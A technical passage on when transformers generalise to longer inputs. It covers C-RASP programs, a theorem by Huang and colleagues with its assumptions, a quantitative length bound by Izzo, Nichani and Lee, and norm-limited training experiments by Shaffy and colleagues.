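A suitable algorithm may use positions only in patterns that repeat at a fixed interval or within a fixed distance of the current token. Many such algorithms can be written in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count earlier tokens with some property and add, subtract and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's or whether its brackets balance, but not whether its number of a's is even (parity). The guarantee does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers.

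This theory correctly predicted the results for the 17 formal languages. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for the 13 on which the transformers generalised and proved that none exists for the other four. They chose the training settings based on performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so only the results at 101 to 150 tokens are an independent test.

The guarantee does not protect against most spurious constants, because it requires correct answers on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. For contextual counting, those inputs include ones with two regions, three regions and so on. If every training input has four regions, the data do not meet this requirement, and the elimination does not rule out a network that compares with the closing brackets.

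The theorem's setting also differs from ordinary training in other ways. The theorem assumes that attention scores grow with the logarithm of the length, that every input begins with a start symbol, and that the training procedure finds a solution of nearly minimal complexity. It does not specify how large $n$ has to be.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimate the necessary training length. For one attention layer with finite precision, they prove that two transformers of the kind Huang and colleagues describe must nearly agree on all inputs if they agree to within $\varepsilon$ on inputs up to a length of order

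$$\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\ \frac{W^2\,\Delta^7\,|\Sigma|^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

Here $p$ is the precision in bits, and $\gamma$ now stands for the smallest gap between different attention scores. $W$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the interval at which position patterns repeat, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, and $\tau$ is the distance within which relative position matters.

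The first term comes from rounding. Because the scores grow with the logarithm of the length $N$, a token that scores $\gamma$ below the best one gets at most $N^{-\gamma}$ times the best token's weight. Once $N^{-\gamma}$ is smaller than $2^{-p}$, the lower-scoring token's weight rounds to zero, and attention becomes a plain average over the highest-scoring tokens. The output then depends mainly on proportions, which a much shorter string can reproduce closely. The second term is the length such a string may need.

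The bound is too large to be a practical recommendation. With 16 bits of precision, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and more than 4 billion for a gap of 0.5. Doubling the number of different tokens multiplies the second term by 64. The bound suggests that tasks with more different tokens and longer position patterns may need longer inputs, but because it is an upper limit, it does not show that a model needs inputs as long as these. Like the theorem of Huang and colleagues, it assumes agreement on all inputs up to the stated length.

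Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Shaffy and colleagues tested their theory by training softmax networks with a limit on the norm of every learned vector and measuring the longest text on which the networks got every count right. Without layer normalisation, this length grew in proportion to the limit, as predicted. With layer normalisation after attention and no learned scale, it grew as the limit to the power of 0.68, close to the predicted 2/3.

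With a learned scale, the exponent was 1.00 instead of the predicted 4/3. At a limit of 3,000, these networks reached texts of 10,000 characters. The construction in the proof works up to 86,535 characters, so the obstacle was now the optimiser rather than the architecture.

Shaffy and colleagues also used Adam, a standard optimiser, to train the softmax model without layer normalisation. The vectors soon reached the minimum length that the theory requires, but the weight of the boundary token relative to a space grew far more slowly. Most of these models produced counts that were close but not correct, even though every input contained a legitimate reference.
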